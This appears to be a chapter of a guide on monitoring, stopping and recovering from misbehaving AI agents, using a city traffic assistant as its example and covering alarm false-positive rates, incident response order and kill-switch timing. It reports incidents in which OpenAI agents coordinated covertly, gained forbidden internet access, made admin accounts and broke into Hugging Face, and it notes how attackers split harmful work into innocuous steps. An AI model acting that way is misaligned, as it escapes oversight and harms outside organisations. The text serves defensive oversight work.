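Suppose the city's departments eventually run many agents, which together take 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of those actions are hostile. A monitor catches 95% of the hostile actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9

Total: about 1,009

The monitor classifies 99% of actions correctly, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 84 hours a day, or more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. The people checking would soon expect every alarm to be false.

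A monitor that caught every hostile action would add only one more real alarm every two days on average, so the city gains more by reducing false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless actions.

The city can also rank alarms by how much harm the action could do. Suppose 2,000 of the daily actions could cause serious harm, such as by sending footage outside or changing a signal, and 8 of the 10 hostile actions are among them.

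| Possible harm | Actions | Hostile actions | Alarms | Real alarms | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 2,000 | 8 | 28 | 7.6 | 2.3 hours |
| Minor | 98,000 | 2 | 982 | 1.9 | 82 hours |

One person could check the 28 serious alarms in a morning, and more than a quarter of them would be real. The other 982 could go to a second automated check. People would then spend their time on the alarms where an attack would do the most damage, although the monitor is no more accurate than before.

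Ranking works less well if an attacker builds a harmful result from harmless-looking steps. OpenAI found that checking single actions isn't enough for agents that work for hours or days, because an action's purpose may become clear only from the whole sequence. The city's monitor should therefore group actions by the place or person they concern and raise one alarm for each group. This could also expose an attacker who splits a search across hundreds of small reports.

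OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that filter alarms before any human responds. The first examines the model's internal activity, the second uses a model as a reviewer, and the last two investigate further. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, the first check runs on every token the model produces, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

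### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI describes the warnings and the response in its technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
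| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that it didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared service, and shut the service down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
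| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm about unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorting the company's security alerts helped detect it. OpenAI learned of the intrusion from a public announcement and at first treated itself as a possible victim.

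Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the warnings and failed to act on others. The main problem before July 7 seems to have been communication. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen an agent use it in May. They treated a sign that agents were working together without permission as a fault in one service. They repaired the service and restarted the evaluations, and by the next day agents had internet access again.

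Better detection might still have helped. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident. An earlier alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff investigated an alarm but let the run continue.

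### The order of response

If the city's auditor discovers that the assistant has been sending footage to a stranger, the staff should respond in roughly this order.

1. *Stop the agent.* Pause the assistant and block its outgoing mail. Pausing preserves what it was doing, whereas deleting it would destroy evidence.
2. *Revoke credentials.* Cancel every token the assistant holds, and look for accounts or keys that it created. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made.
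3. *Isolate shared services.* Disconnect the clip cache and the report store, since other agents may read whatever the attacker left there. OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that its agents had used for messages.
4. *Preserve evidence.* Copy the logs, the assistant's notes and the contents of the cache before anyone repairs them.
5. *Tell those affected.* Contact the people in the footage, taking care not to alert an abuser, and warn other cities that use the same assistant.
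6. *Restore from a known good state.* Rebuild the assistant from copies made before the attack, and fix the flaw that let the attacker in.

Different people can do some of these steps at the same time, and the fifth in particular shouldn't wait for a complete investigation. When OpenAI reported some stolen credentials to Hugging Face on July 20, Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. It had also seen OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. By sharing what they had found, the two companies established within a day that they were probably investigating the same incident.

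Stopping a system completely can take much longer than the first response. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations soon after the alarm of July 19, but didn't report until July 23 that the whole family of research models was shut down. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, then found and shut down another version from the same family on July 29. The city should keep a list of every running copy of its assistant so that nobody has to search for them during an emergency.

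Investigators may also need an AI model that they can run themselves. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's questions about attack commands from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they need it.

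Yesterday's backup may already contain the attacker's changes. If an attacker planted a false note nine days ago, every backup since then contains it. The city would have to restore the backup from ten days ago and then add the later reports again, still labelled as untrusted. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, checked that the software it distributes was clean, and began replacing credentials beyond those it knew the attackers had taken.

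The restored system can return in stages. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI did this with another internal model that had kept looking for ways around its restrictions. The company halted access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then allowed restricted use. The city could first let the system handle broken lights, which need no footage, and add blocked lanes a week later.

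### Who can order a stop, and how fast

Any operator in the city should be able to stop the assistant without asking a manager. Restarting it should require both the manager and the auditor, because people under pressure to restore a service may overlook an unfixed flaw. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alarms is false.

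How long an attack lasts depends on the time it takes to detect it, decide what to do and carry out the stop:

total time = detection + decision + halt

On September 20, an agent in training at OpenAI got online and sent questions to an outside chatbot. As Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alarm went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm, or about 162 minutes after the first question got through.

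OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the changes that followed. Training now takes place without live internet access, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has accessed the internet. A central system can also halt any research job. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

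If that halt had been available in September, and staff had taken their full 30 minutes to decide, the agent would have had about 43 minutes before being stopped. A working automatic stop would have reduced this to about 13 minutes. Once a halt takes seconds, most of the delay comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

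An automatic stop needs regular testing, as the September failure shows. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order telling officials to work towards a kill switch for the most capable models and to test it regularly. One bill in Congress would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, while another would leave the decision to the companies. Either approach would be difficult in practice because large models run in data centres around the world, and a company may not control all of them.

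Staff also have to report problems that no monitor detects. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI introduced an internal process for this in September. Such a process might have brought the observations from May to the people responsible for the July response.

### Making actions easy to undo

Stopping the assistant 20 minutes late does little harm if the city can undo what the assistant did in the meantime. The designer can decide how to reverse each of the assistant's actions.

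| Action | How to undo it | What the city can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Change a signal | The change expires after ten minutes | Delay to an ambulance in the meantime |
| Close a report | Keep the report for 30 days and let staff reopen it | A pothole that stayed open longer |
| Reply to a resident | Hold the message for 15 minutes before sending | Anything sent before the stop |
| Release footage | None | The recipient has seen it |

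Holding each reply for 15 minutes before sending it gives staff time to cancel it. If a hijacked assistant wrote one harmful reply every 10 seconds and staff stopped it after 12 minutes, all 72 replies would still be waiting. If staff took 30 minutes, 90 of the 180 replies would already have gone out.

A person should approve any release of footage beforehand, because a release can't be undone once a stranger has seen the video. The assistant can take reversible actions without approval, provided that the previous version is kept somewhere it can't reach. Otherwise, an attacker using the assistant could change a record and then delete the copy the city needs to restore it.

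### Running the traffic signals without the assistant

Halting a training run does no immediate harm to people outside the company, so OpenAI can let its systems stop when there is doubt. Control Room even stops model output if Control Room itself fails. But turning off the city's traffic signals or holding them on red would cause crashes or block ambulances, so the signals need a safe way to keep working.

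Each junction can store a fixed plan with green times for the morning, the afternoon and the night. When the city stops the assistant, its last timings expire within ten minutes and the junction returns to the stored plan, even if the attacker has cut the connection to the control room. The junction switches at the end of the current cycle so that no light jumps from green to red. Operators can also restore the plan immediately or set a junction by hand for an ambulance.

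Fixed signal timings will cause longer queues because they can't respond to a crash or a football match. Replies to residents' reports will also be slower. If the city receives 200 reports a day and each takes a person six minutes, the work takes 20 hours, or two and a half shifts. With one spare operator, the city can handle 80 a day. It should start with broken signals and blocked ambulance routes, and tell residents who reported other problems to expect a delay.

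The city has to rehearse this, and could do so by turning the assistant off for one quiet morning every three months, and once a year without warning the operators. A rehearsal might reveal that an operator's password has expired, that nobody remembers how to change a signal by hand, or that a junction's stored plan dates from before a new school opened. Rehearsals will make some drivers late, but they would lose more time if the city discovered these problems during an attack.

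### False stops and late stops

Stopping the assistant at every alarm would make it useless, while waiting for certainty would give an attacker hours. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *L* is the harm that an immediate stop would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping, the city should stop when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose an hour without the assistant costs the city $500 in staff time and traffic delays, and stopping it too late would allow $20,000 of harm. Stopping it is then worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 2.5%. The alarms about serious harm are well above that threshold, since 28% of them are real. Only about 0.2% of the other alarms are real, so they need further checking before the assistant is stopped.

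Practising manual operation makes it less expensive to stop the assistant, so the city can do so on much weaker evidence. If nobody could run the traffic office without the assistant, an hour's stop might cost $15,000. The city would then need to be 75% sure of an attack before stopping it, and even the serious alarms would not make it that sure.

It can also stop only part of the system. About 20 of the 28 serious alarms each day would be false, so shutting everything down for an hour each time would cost $10,000 a day. A prankster could increase that cost by triggering alarms on purpose. Pausing only the suspicious task would delay one resident's reply while an operator checks the task. If several tasks look suspicious at once, the operator can stop the assistant completely.

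Central controls bring their own risks. In December 2024, OpenAI disrupted or stopped all its services for more than four hours, without any attack, when it introduced new monitoring software across its computers. A system that can halt everything needs careful testing, and its operator should introduce changes on a few machines first.

Pausing the evaluation on June 27, 2026, would have delayed some research, but stopping later was disruptive too. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. The staff on call in June couldn't have known all this, and stopping at every similar alarm would have been a poor rule if nearly all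 of them had turned out to be harmless.

But they were also deciding for people outside the company. A false stop would have hurt OpenAI, while much of the harm from a late one fell on Hugging Face. The city's traffic office is in a similar position, because every interruption hurts the office, while passers-by suffer if their footage gets out. The auditor should therefore help set the threshold for stopping the assistant.
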